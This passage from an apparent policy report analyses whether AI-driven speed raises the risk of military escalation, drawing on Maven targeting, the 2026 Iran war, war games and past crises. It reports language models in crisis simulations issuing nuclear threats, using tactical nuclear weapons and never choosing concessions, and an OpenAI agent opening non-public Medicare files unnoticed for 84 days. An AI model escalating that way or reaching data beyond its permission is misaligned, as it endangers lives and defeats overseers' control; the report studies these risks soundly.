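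The number of participants makes a bigger difference than Mallery's comparison suggests. More than 15,000 accounts traded the E-mini in the four days that Kirilenko and colleagues studied. In a market that large, one firm that stops following a trend barely changes the loop gain, and the firms that stopped in 2010 made matters worse because they had been among the buyers. When only two states are responding to each other, either can break the loop alone by not responding, though waiting is risky because the other state's move might be the start of an attack.

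Two states also make fewer moves, since governments in a crisis may take hours or days over each significant step, whereas the high-frequency accounts together made about six trades a second. A disturbance therefore has fewer rounds in which to compound. Most crises would end, or turn into war for some other reason, long before the 51 rounds of repricing that the textbook went through. However, two militaries' automated systems may seldom react to each other in peacetime, so their owners might first learn the loop gain in a crisis. Kirilenko and colleagues, by contrast, could compare the crash with three ordinary days of trading.

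The need for political approval is probably the strongest reason to doubt the comparison. A trading program needs no permission for each order, whereas most governments require someone to authorise the use of force. That official may stop a chain of reactions, but only with enough time and information to refuse. An official who approves whatever the software recommends only delays the response. Governments also authorise some responses in advance, as when American bomber crews started their engines during the false alarm of June 1980.

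The remaining differences between markets and war make states look more vulnerable. The Chicago exchange stopped every E-mini trader at the same moment, so waiting put no firm at a disadvantage. War has no such arbiter, as Scharre noted, and a commander who pauses cannot be sure that the other side will too. Exchanges can also undo some of the damage. After the market closed on 6 May, they and the industry's own regulator cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40 p.m. This remedy had a drawback, since some firms had stopped trading partly because they feared that a cancellation would leave them with only one half of a deal. But most investors got their money back or never lost it. Nobody can undo the sinking of a ship, and the country that lost it may retaliate even after both sides have established that the first shot was a mistake.

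These differences affect some military activities more than others. A decision to mobilise an army is rare, public and political, so the flash crash is a poor guide to it. Drones patrolling close to each other, or programs defending and probing the same computer networks, are much more like trading programs. They can make many small moves within seconds under pre-approved orders, but there is no equivalent of an exchange to halt them.

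## Where AI shortens military reaction times

Militaries were trying to react faster long before they had AI. CNA's *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military ‘kill chains’* traces how American forces shortened the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. In the Second World War, photographing a target and completing a file on it could take weeks or months. In 1991, an Iraqi crew could fire a Scud missile and be miles away by the time American radar had located the launcher. In November 2002, the CIA killed an al-Qaeda leader in Yemen with a drone that could both watch a target and fire at it.

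AI mainly shortens the time people take to work out what they are looking at and decide whether to attack it. Once an armed drone is circling over its target, this accounts for most of the remaining delay, and the speed of the weapon hardly matters. Watson (2026) makes a similar distinction in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality*, which describes Chinese doctrine as aiming for "faster coherence" as well as faster weapons. A coherent force can understand the situation and act before its opponent has organised a response.

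A military reaction has five steps:

1. Detecting: a sensor picks something up.
2. Interpreting: someone works out what it is and what it means.
3. Deciding: staff choose a response.
4. Approving: a person with authority agrees to it.
5. Acting: forces carry it out.

Weapon speed affects only the fifth step, and decision speed covers the other four. Making one step much faster may shorten the whole reaction only modestly. Suppose a reaction takes six hours, with four for detecting and interpreting, one for deciding and approving, and one for the aircraft to arrive. If software cuts the first four hours to a minute, that part becomes 240 times as fast, but the opponent still faces a reaction that takes just over two hours, about a third of the original time.

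### Detecting and interpreting

Much of the public information about these steps concerns the Maven Smart System, software that the American company Palantir builds for the US military. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains how it works. Maven puts satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on a single map. In 2024, the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. Image-recognition models mark possible targets with a yellow box, and analysts confirm or reject the labels. Language models, including Anthropic's Claude, can then look for patterns across thousands of detections and answer questions about them.

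AI could plausibly save a lot of time here because people could not keep up with the data. An executive at the satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalled that staff used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. If he was right, software that did all the collecting could make the work more than 30 times as fast without shortening the analysis. This kind of speed does not weaken restraint, because staff were not reconsidering decisions while they collected data.

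AI screening may even strengthen restraint. In *War games*, a Bloomberg report reprinted by Jewish World Review, Central Command spokesman Captain Timothy Hawkins said that AI did the initial screening in the Iran campaign so that analysts could concentrate on verification. *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets* supports the need for verification with older tests, in which the software identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. CSIS considers Maven much better now but gives no newer accuracy figure.

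The best-known claim about time comes from Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command. In a video released on 11 March 2026 about the campaign against Iran, which the United States and Israel had attacked on 28 February, he said that AI tools turn processes that took "hours and sometimes even days into seconds" (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, 2026). He didn't name the tools or the processes. If he meant searching an archive of drone video, for example, his claim could be true, but we would still know little about how long a strike takes from start to finish.

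*Statement from Adm. Brad Cooper Before the House Committee on Armed Services* (Cooper, 2026), delivered in May, gives detailed figures for the war, including more than 13,500 strikes in 38 days, but does not estimate how much time AI saved.

Other figures measure output instead. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before Maven. But Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) quotes Cooper calling the campaign nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. If he meant targets per day, American forces hit about half as many in 2003 without Maven, and the improvement is closer to twofold than tenfold. Some of that improvement must also come from better weapons and from target lists that planners drew up before the war. Strikes averaged about 355 a day over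 the 38 days, roughly a third of the first day's pace.

CSIS also relays an anonymous official's claim that language models have sped up targeting by a further factor of five. The journalist Katrina Manson interviewed the official for her book *Project Maven*.

Outsiders have little information to check any of this against. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits spending for Congress, found in April 2025 that the Pentagon was not tracking progress towards concrete goals in the wider programme that now includes Maven. The Pentagon's inspector general may have better information, but the final report of its *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency’s Integration of Maven* is classified.

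### Deciding with 20 people instead of 2,000

Maven also helps staff choose a response. It uses time, distance and fuel to rank the aircraft and other weapons that could strike a target, then sends the chosen option up the chain of command. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said this work used to involve eight or nine separate systems.

Maven's supporters often cite a comparison from Probasco (2024), *Building the Tech Coalition*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven through exercises called Scarlet Dragon. The corps's targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of the more than 2,000 staff in the cell that chose urgent targets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

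The comparison is between two different cells, one in an exercise and the other in a war, although CNA's article describes them as one team that shrank from 2,000 to 20. It measures staff rather than time, so the small cell, which equalled the large one's performance, was not necessarily faster. Probasco's team relied on interviews and watched one exercise, and the study does not explain how performance was measured. A cell in an exercise also has an easier job, since nobody is trying to deceive it or cut its communications.

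If 20 people can do the work of 2,000, the other 1,980 could be used to speed up reactions or strengthen restraint. A commander could form 99 more cells of the same size, or assign some of the people to check the targets that the first cell picks. Army leaders have described a goal of choosing or dismissing 1,000 targets in an hour, which favours speed. If 20 people shared that work equally, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

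### Approving and acting

American officials emphasise that people still approve every strike. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, told the Senate that "humans make decisions". Lyngaas (2026) explains in the CNN report *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the law makes commanders responsible for those decisions but sets no explicit limits on where AI can be used in the steps leading up to them.

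*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Military Times, 2026) reports testimony from a hearing on military AI held by a human rights commission of the US House of Representatives on 16 September 2026. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that AI had shortened some decisions in Ukraine from hours to minutes. She argued that the person who makes the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the software's recommendation. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she said. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said the faster process also makes it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone really exercised judgement.

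The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) lists five witnesses from human rights groups and research institutes, and none from the Pentagon or Palantir. The witnesses described a risk but did not measure it. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but ten officers working in parallel would have had 14 minutes for each. An outsider who doesn't know how many officers shared the work cannot tell how carefully they checked each target. The military's own records may not help either. CNA reports that the military says it has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in particular airstrikes.

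Faster approval matters for escalation because officers are supposed to judge at this step whether a strike should go ahead. *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (Summers, 2026) describes British practice, in which a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. A lawful strike might still anger a neighbouring country or split an alliance. No fixed rule settles whether a strike is wise, and considering that question is the most likely source of restraint. AI can assemble the evidence for both advisers much faster, but the policy adviser still needs time to think.

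Some of the Pentagon's restraint has weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. In May 2026, its inspector general found that staff responsible for preventing and investigating civilian harm had left or moved to other jobs, funding for a database had ended, and a senior committee had stopped meeting. If targeting speeds up while the people who study mistakes leave, reactions quicken more than restraint does. In Richardson's equations, speed is destabilising under that condition.

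AI saves the least time in the last step. Aircraft flew more than 10,200 sorties over Iran, and software did not make them fly faster. Speed did not increase Iran's reactions. By 10 March, Iran's drone attacks had fallen by 83 per cent and its ballistic missile attacks by 90 per cent, according to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. When only one side is fast, it may destroy the other's means of reacting and so lower the loop gain. Mallery's argument concerns crises that have not yet become wars, between rivals who both speed up, so this war does not test it, but the war does show why militaries want speed regardless of his argument.

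### Official strategies on speed

The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, set out the current American strategy in a memo on 9 January. It wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Most of the memo is about adopting AI quickly, though commentators often read these lines as being about combat. The department wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and the memo creates a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by law.

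Some of the memo does concern reaction time. One of its seven leading projects, Agent Network, is to develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The memo also requires monthly reports on "operational cycle-time" for all seven. It doesn't require reports on how quickly a unit can detect a mistake or call off an attack, so managers will see any improvement in reaction times but may not notice if these safeguards don't keep pace.

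Fast adoption can also weaken restraint if testing falls behind. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying that barriers in areas such as testing now count as "operational risks". In June 2026, the GAO warned that the push to field weapons faster could outpace the independent office that tests them, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Testing can show how strongly American systems react, but not the loop gain, which also depends on the other side's reactions.

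Chinese sources describe similar aims. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* examined thousands of requests for proposals that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024, and found that the military wanted AI to combine data and speed up decisions. According to Chinascope, which summarises Chinese media in English, a People's Daily article from January 2026 calls for redesigning command and control to make it faster and more adaptable.

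The most striking Chinese figure is doubtful. According to Reuters, researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their system, built on the DeepSeek language model, assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. They said human planners would need 48 hours, or 3,600 times as long. Reuters could not verify this. At that pace, human planners would spend about 17 seconds on each scenario, which can hardly be careful planning.

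Each country's progress also encourages the other's. Liu reports in *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* that PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, used the American campaign as a reason to adopt AI faster. The American memo's case for moving quickly likewise relies on describing military AI as a race. Each round of this reinforcing loop takes months or years, and the loop could leave both countries with faster systems before either has faced the other in a crisis.

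### Missile defence, drones, cyber operations and nuclear warning

Air and missile defence is the most automated of these activities, and was before the current generation of AI. Summers notes that some air defences complete an engagement without human intervention, within narrow limits that people set in advance. Consulting a minister would take too long when a missile will land in minutes. During the Iran war, American and allied defences intercepted more than 6,000 drones and 1,500 ballistic missiles, an average of one every seven minutes. Cooper credits better cooperation between the allies in a statement that does not mention AI.

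Fast missile defence can also help restrain a crisis. A missile that explodes harmlessly in the air gives the target's government less to retaliate for, so a good defence can lead to a weaker response. But the system might shoot down an airliner or a neighbour's aircraft by mistake, which would give governments a new incident to react to.

Drones vary much more. A propeller-driven attack drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour needs five and a half hours to cover 1,000 kilometres, so faster software at its base saves little. Over a front line, where drones are already in the air, recognising a target and deciding to attack can take up most of the reaction time, so Mysyshyn's "hours to minutes" is believable there. Drones are also cheap, which can make governments less reluctant to use them. Cooper told Congress that new American attack drones cost about a tenth as much per result as the weapons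 they replaced. But a government that loses a drone loses no crew, which gives it less reason to retaliate.

In cyber operations, programs could act within seconds long before modern AI. In June 2017, the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world within hours. Britain and the United States publicly blamed the Russian military in February 2018, almost eight months later. AI can help attackers find weaknesses faster and help defenders close them faster. Closing a weakness quickly restrains the exchange because it stops the attack without hitting back. Identifying the attacker takes longer because it may require secret intelligence and a political decision to publish it. A government that lets software retaliate before it has identified the attacker risks hitting the wrong country.

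Nuclear warning has the highest stakes and, officially at least, the least automation at the approval step. Sensors and computers already detect launches quickly, so AI could save time mainly in interpreting the data. Officers could use that time to check alarms, which would strengthen restraint, unless leaders planned for a shorter deadline and reacted sooner. Governments publish too little about their warning centres to show which is happening.

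### Fast action and slow correction

A civilian case from Australia shows that correction can lag far behind an AI system's actions. On 18 June 2026, an AI agent belonging to OpenAI opened non-public files of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of this 84 days later, on 10 September. The incident did not cause an international crisis.

For those 84 days, the Australian government did not know what had happened, so the delay gave it no chance to reconsider anything and did not act as a restraint. If the agent had gone on to do something worse in that time, nobody in the government could have asked OpenAI to stop it.

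A similar discovery between rivals would be harder to handle. Suppose a defence ministry found that a rival's AI agent had been reading its files for 12 weeks. The rival government might truthfully say that nobody had ordered this, but the ministry would have to decide whether to believe it.

### Slow forces and political decisions

Most of what matters in a crisis is still slow, which is the strongest practical objection to the idea that AI will speed up escalation. Ships take days or weeks to cross an ocean, troops need transport and supplies, and governments consult allies and argue among themselves. The Iran war fits this pattern. An American aircraft carrier, with Cooper aboard, was in the Arabian Sea on 7 February, three weeks before the first strikes. AI helped choose and process targets once the war had begun, but President Trump ordered the attack, and nothing suggests that AI determined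 its timing.

This objection rules out many cases. An exchange can run at machine speed only where its pace depends on how fast each side decides rather than how fast forces move. Examples include air defences, drones already over a contested border and programs inside computer networks.

But a fast clash can still start a crisis that unfolds over days or weeks. If patrol drones on both sides of a border respond to each other every ten seconds, and each response is 10 per cent stronger than the last, the exchange grows to about 5.6 times its original size in three minutes. On the earlier scale of hostility, where scores below 2 fade and scores above it grow, an incident that began at 0.5 would reach 2.8 before either government had heard of it. Even if the governments then responded at the usual speed of diplomacy, the crisis could still end badly, because hostility would already be above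 the threshold.

They would at least have time to investigate, unlike people in a purely automated exchange. How much that helps depends partly on the records. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who testified at the September hearing, warned that it can be hard to reconstruct how a complex AI system reached a recommendation, and that a small change in the input can produce a very different output. A government whose drones fired first might truthfully tell its rival that it had not intended an attack, but be unable to show why the drones fired, or even to find out for itself.

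## Evidence from war games, experiments and past crises

### War games with experienced players

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020) describes a war game in which players used AI and autonomous systems in a conventional conflict. It reports that the speed of those systems "did lead to inadvertent escalation", roughly as Mallery predicted. But this was a single exploratory game with no slower version for comparison, and the systems differed from crewed ones in more than speed. Players could choose how much autonomy to give them, and used the settings to signal resolve. Letting a weapon act alone made it faster, but also removed the person who might have held it back. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. If so, the same systems might have escalated the conflict even if they had reacted more slowly.

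CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a more controlled test, which the think tank ran in 2023 with 29 players who had at least ten years of national security experience. They played the government of Green State, whose ally was in a maritime dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. The organisers randomly split them into two groups and gave both the same briefing, but told only one group how much AI Purple State used. Purple State then struck the ally's bases, killing four of Green State's military advisers. In the last round, it attacked Green State's own airfields, satellites and early-warning radars.

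The groups did not differ significantly in how forceful their first responses were, or in how they rated the risk of nuclear escalation. In the last round, however, the players who knew nothing about Purple State's AI chose more aggressive conventional strikes, hoping that a decisive response would make up for their ignorance. This was the only significant difference in six comparisons. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, six independent comparisons would produce at least one by chance about a quarter of the time. The players in each group also discussed the crisis together, so their answers were not independent.

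The game did not vary anyone's reaction time, so it did not test the effect of speed. Purple State also followed a script and could not respond to the players. A game designed this way can measure how strongly one side reacts (its gain), but not the combined effect of both sides reacting to each other (the loop gain).

The discussions are still informative, because players in both groups looked for ways to gain time. Some were willing to slow their own operations to make room for diplomacy. CSIS treats this as evidence against the claim that AI leads to inadvertent escalation, and it does suggest that experienced people value time when they can get it. But other players discussed attacking Purple State's decision-making systems to slow the crisis down, and such an attack might also cut off the officials who could end it.

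People may care more about the damage an attack does than about whether AI carried it out. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* describes a Washington workshop where participants ranked possible responses to a mass attack by AI-enabled drones in the Baltic region. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare, such as jamming, followed by physical strikes, cyber operations and directed-energy weapons. They considered it politically unacceptable to disable the drones with the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear weapon. The Atlantic Council concludes that the target, the damage and the casualties determine how far a conflict escalates.

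If so, the presence of AI does not necessarily raise the gain. However, workshop participants have time to compare their options, so their ranking does not show what they would choose with two minutes to decide. The Atlantic Council itself warns that having less time can impair judgement.

### Incidents with drones and automated weapons

The importance of casualties may also explain a finding about drones. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg used war games, surveys and discussions to compare how militaries respond to losing a drone and to losing a crewed aircraft. According to an article in The Forge, an Australian defence website, he found that losing a drone usually provokes milder retaliation. Replacing crewed aircraft with drones should therefore lower the gain.

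The article itself argues that drones make escalation more likely, because commanders take more risks when no crew is in danger. Drones can cause more initial incidents and still reduce the number of further incidents that each one causes. In the earlier example of chains of incidents, each incident caused an average of 0.84 others, and the average chain contained about six. If drones reduced the 0.84 to 0.5, the average chain would contain two. Three times as many initial incidents would bring the total back to its old level, but the chains would be much further from growing without limit.

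The article's main example is from 10 February 2018. An armed Iranian drone flew from Syria into Israeli airspace, and Israel shot it down. Israel then attacked the airbase the drone had come from, and Syrian missiles brought down an Israeli F-16. Israel responded by striking Syrian air defences and military positions near Damascus. The exchange continued until Russia intervened. For several rounds, each reply was more serious than the last, so the gain seems to have been above one. But people ordered the Israeli strikes, and the widest of them followed the loss of a crewed aircraft, as Lin-Greenberg's finding would suggest.

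A second case shows how delay can allow restraint. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American Global Hawk surveillance drone. President Trump ordered a retaliatory strike, then cancelled it less than an hour before it was due because of concerns about escalation and proportionality. The United States instead carried out cyberattacks on Iranian radar installations and missile batteries. If the strike had followed the order within a minute, Trump could not have changed his mind. But he might have thought longer before giving an order he could not take back.

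In the deadliest case, on 3 July 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The article in The Forge blames the ship's automated Aegis system for identifying the airliner as an attacking fighter. But the US Navy's investigation found that Aegis had correctly tracked the aircraft as it climbed, and that the crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, misread the information. They fired about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

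If the Navy was right, the lack of time contributed to the disaster even though the automated system worked, which fits Mallery's argument. But the disaster did not start a wider war. Iran's leaders called the attack deliberate and urged Iranians to fight America, but about two weeks later they accepted a United Nations call for a ceasefire in their war with Iraq.

The article cites the journalist Yuval Abraham, who reported that an Israeli AI system called Lavender generated more than 37,000 potential targets in Gaza and that people spent about 20 seconds reviewing each one. He put its error rate as high as 10 per cent. The Israeli military has disputed his account. If he is right, the army used much of the time that AI saved to process more targets instead of checking each one more carefully. The case is only weak evidence about escalation between states, because Lavender was not responding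 to a rival's automated system.

### Language models as players

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play against each other as leaders of two invented nuclear powers in crisis, over 21 games and 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intended action and chose an actual one, which could differ from the announced one. Neither saw the other's choice until both had decided. The 30 options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored them from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only verbal descriptions.

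*King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (King's College London, 2026) reports that both sides made nuclear threats or alerts in 95 per cent of 21 games, and at least one side did so in all of them. In 20 games, at least one side also used tactical nuclear weapons.

The rules encouraged escalation, because the side that chose the more forceful action gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a large enough lead won the game. The high rates are therefore weak evidence of how often the same models would recommend nuclear weapons under other rules. It is more worrying that no model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing. After nuclear-level actions, opponents de-escalated only a quarter of the time. This does not show that the gain was above one, because the other three quarters may include replies that were no stronger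 than the move they answered.

Payne's results on deadlines seem to bear directly on decision time. Nine games had no explicit deadline, and twelve had a time limit. GPT-5.2 was cautious without a deadline, but its median peak on the escalation scale rose from 175 to 900 with one. Against the other models, it won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight with one. If deadlines made no difference, a split in wins at least this uneven would occur by chance about 6 per cent of the time. The change in escalation is clearer, since GPT-5.2 never went above 450, the level at which tactical nuclear use begins, in a game without a deadline, and it reached at least 450 in every game with one.

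Most of this change came from one model. Claude's median peak was about 850 in both kinds of game. Payne also acknowledges that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so other features of those scenarios may have contributed.

With the deadlines, a losing side knew when its defeat would become final, but nothing happened faster. The models went through the same steps on every turn and still learned of each other's moves one turn later. The result matters for crisis stability because a known deadline resembles Schelling's premium on haste, which faster weapons can increase. But it does not show that a shorter lag raises the gain from haste.

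Payne's games offer some evidence that the size of reactions matters more than their speed. In a scenario about defending an ally, GPT-5.2 played itself for 40 turns and neither side escalated above 125. Claude and Gemini reached 850 in the same scenario within 16 turns. Both games had a one-turn lag, so the difference must have come from how the models responded. But each pairing played this scenario only once.

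Time pressure can also lead to agreement. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), language models negotiated against a real clock. The researchers told some models the time limit only once, showed others a countdown, and gave others just a reminder on each turn to act with urgency. Models that got the reminders made the most deals, and those told the limit only once made the fewest. An urgent model can avoid failure in a negotiation by closing a deal, but in Payne's game the surest way to avoid defeat was to escalate. The models also seemed to track elapsed time poorly, so the wording of a prompt may affect them more than the time they actually have.

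Earlier experiments used models that developers have since replaced. In one by Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues, all five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict (Stanford HAI, 2024). The only model trained without human feedback escalated the most. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared 107 national security experts with teams simulated by AI models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts.

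*Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (National Security Institute, 2024) describes a counterexample, a December 2023 Taiwan crisis game in which the human team was at times aggressive, while the AI's advice was more reactive and defensive.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues tested newer models on a much larger scale in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). They gave eight models 151 scenarios in many versions and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8 to 23 per cent of answers. Almost all of these were threats, and the model that used nuclear weapons most often did so in only 1.9 per cent of its answers.

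That is far below the rate in Payne's games, partly because each scenario in the benchmark involves only one decision. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision had carried an independent 1.9 per cent chance of nuclear use, about 45 per cent of games would have included at least one use. Repetition can therefore make a rare choice fairly likely, although it would not explain all of the difference. Faster reactions could have the same effect by allowing more decisions before somebody halts the exchange, though the effect would be smaller in a crisis that is already fading.

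Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, shuffling the order of the answer options. All five answers matched for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike led three of the eight models to make nuclear choices more often. Researchers who ran only a few games could easily mistake this kind of variation for an effect of speed.

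### July 1914 and reciprocity between states

The article in The Forge cites the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the alarm over the NATO exercise Able Archer in 1983 and the Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan in 1999 as cases in which slow decisions left time for restraint. None led to nuclear war, but a list of only contained crises cannot show that slowness was the reason. The crisis of 1914 was also slow and still led to war, with Britain declaring war 37 days after the assassination in Sarajevo.

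In *Perception and Action in the 1914 Crisis* (1968), the political scientists Ole Holsti, Robert North and Richard Brody compared reactions in that crisis with the moves that prompted them. They rated how violent each side's actions were and analysed leaders' messages to see how hostile those actions had seemed to them. Germany and Austria-Hungary tended to see the actions of France, Russia and Britain as more violent than they were, while those three countries tended to underestimate the violence of German and Austro-Hungarian actions.

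As in Richardson's equations, moderation on one side may not prevent escalation if the other side reacts too strongly. The study cannot show whether the loop gain was above one, because its scale ranks actions by violence but does not measure how many times as violent one is as another. The crisis also had causes outside this loop. Austria-Hungary aimed its ultimatum of 23 July at Serbia, and many historians think Vienna wanted a war with Serbia whatever the other alliance did.

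Holsti also found that leaders became more concerned about time pressure as the crisis got worse. They had reason to be, because Austria-Hungary gave Serbia 48 hours to reply and Germany later gave Russia 12. But this does not show that the faster pace caused the hostility, because a government that already expects war has good reasons to set short deadlines and mobilise early.

Other researchers have looked for reciprocity over longer periods by turning news reports into "event data", a record of who did what to whom, and scoring each action from friendly to hostile. *Three-Way Street* (1990), by Joshua Goldstein and John Freeman, used such data to show that the United States, the Soviet Union and China tended to respond to each other in kind. This supports Mallery's assumption that rivals form feedback loops. It does not show that disturbances grow, because a state that answers hostility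 with slightly less hostility is also responding in kind.

In event data, a change in speed can also look like a change in gain. Suppose two states exchange four reactions a month, each 90 per cent as strong as the one before (a gain of 0.9). A disturbance will fall to about 66 per cent of its original strength in a month. With eight reactions a month, it will fall to 43 per cent. Someone who compared only monthly totals might conclude that the states had started reacting more mildly, when they had only become faster. With a gain of 1.1, the same speed-up would make their reactions look stronger. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to know when each reaction occurred and which move prompted it.

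### An experiment that would isolate speed

None of the war games, model simulations or historical studies described here varied reaction speed alone. An experiment could do so if it changed the lag between moves without changing the time people have to think.

Two teams would begin each game with the same forces, options and small disturbance, such as a collision between patrol boats. The organisers would randomly set the lag to one or four hours of game time, and would separately give the teams two or ten real minutes to choose each move. The game clock would stop while they chose, so some teams would react quickly in game time but still have ten real minutes to think. Every game would cover 12 hours of game time. Judges who did not know the settings would score the force of each move, and the gain would be the score of each reply divided by the score of the move it answered.

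If the gain were the same for both lags, Mallery would be wrong to infer that faster reactions raise the gain. The faster games could still end with more hostility, but only because they contained more moves and the gain was already above one. If a shorter lag raised the gain even when teams had ten minutes to think, a likely reason would be that quick moves look more threatening. If the gain rose only when thinking time was short, time to think would be the main restraint on escalation. In half of the games, the organisers could also send a report after three hours saying that the collision had been an accident. This would test whether waiting helps mainly when new information arrives.

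*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gave language models the same crisis history in different languages, so that opponents' behaviour and earlier turns could not affect the comparison. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often in Japanese than in English. A researcher could use the same design to test the effect of faster reactions by changing the stated reaction time instead of the language.

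Defense One (2026) describes a study of 236 West Point cadets and 702 members of the public. Participants identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Adding a randomly assigned time limit would show whether hurry makes people more likely to accept bad advice. But people might instead distrust the software. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) quotes the abstract of an experiment that found strong distrust of algorithmic advice, especially when many bystanders might be harmed. Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt have built a virtual-reality simulation in which the user plays an American president who learns of an incoming missile attack. Researchers could use it to compare the effects of different deadlines.

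The main obstacle is the number of games needed. Suppose 30 per cent of slow games and 45 per cent of fast ones ended in a serious crisis. Researchers would need about 160 games at each speed to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. With two teams of three people in each game, that would take 1,920 participants, compared with the 29 in the CSIS games. Researchers could run the same number of games cheaply with language models, but the results would apply mainly to crises in which software chooses the moves.

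## Ways to lower the gain or strengthen restraint

In Richardson's equations, speeding up restraint as much as reactions is enough to stop faster reactions from amplifying small disturbances beyond what the international system can absorb. But restraint is unlikely to keep up without deliberate effort. The Pentagon, for example, has asked for reports on how fast its new AI systems act, but not on how fast they can stop. Mallery, drawing on Deutsch, wrote that only "new control mechanisms" could prevent the amplification. That is too strong, since faster restraint would also work in Richardson's equations, and he did not specify a mechanism for crises between states.

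The main proposals would do one of four things:

- Make reactions weaker, by limiting automatic retaliation and the authority that leaders delegate in advance.
- Make reactions slower, by requiring human decisions or deliberate pauses.
- Make restraint faster, through hotlines, agreements about incidents, and AI that helps leaders check warnings.
- Keep a clash from spreading, by separating nuclear command from automated conventional systems and lowering alert levels.

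### Weaker reactions

A military can limit what its software or local commanders may do without approval. It might let a patrol drone jam a rival that has jammed it, but not shoot at it. If no automatic reply is stronger than the move it answers, the gain cannot rise above one, however fast the drones are.

Measuring the other side's move accurately is difficult. In 1914, Germany and Austria-Hungary tended to see their rivals' actions as more violent than they were, and sensors and software can also overestimate force. Suppose both sides program their drones to reply with 90 per cent of the force they detect, but each overestimates the other's moves by a quarter. Each side's real gain is then about 1.13 and the loop gain is about 1.27, so the exchange grows although both sides believe they are calming it. If both cut their replies equally, they would have to reply with less than 80 per cent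 of what they detect for the exchange to shrink. One side could also achieve this alone by cutting its replies to 60 per cent, which would lower the loop gain to about 0.84.

Michael Horowitz proposes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that countries promise to keep a person in every nuclear launch decision. They could still use AI to recognise missile launches or watch other countries' forces, but not to trigger a launch. This would rule out a fully automatic version of the Soviet Perimeter system.

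Horowitz argues that governments that fear a disarming first strike have the least reason to sign a promise of human control. He suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, might be more tempted by automation than countries whose forces are more likely to survive such a strike. Autocrats might also prefer software to officers who could refuse an order. The promise may therefore appeal most to governments that were least likely to automate anyway.

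Delegating authority to people carries a similar risk. In the late 1950s, President Eisenhower authorised some American commanders to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. In the early 1960s, the United States began fitting weapons with electronic locks, called permissive action links, which open only with a code. The locks enforce the limit physically, so they work even if a frightened commander ignores the rules. Horowitz thinks sharing an equivalent safeguard for AI might be among the easiest forms of cooperation, because it would make a rival's weapons safer without making them more effective. He adds that nobody yet knows how it would work technically.

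### Slower reactions

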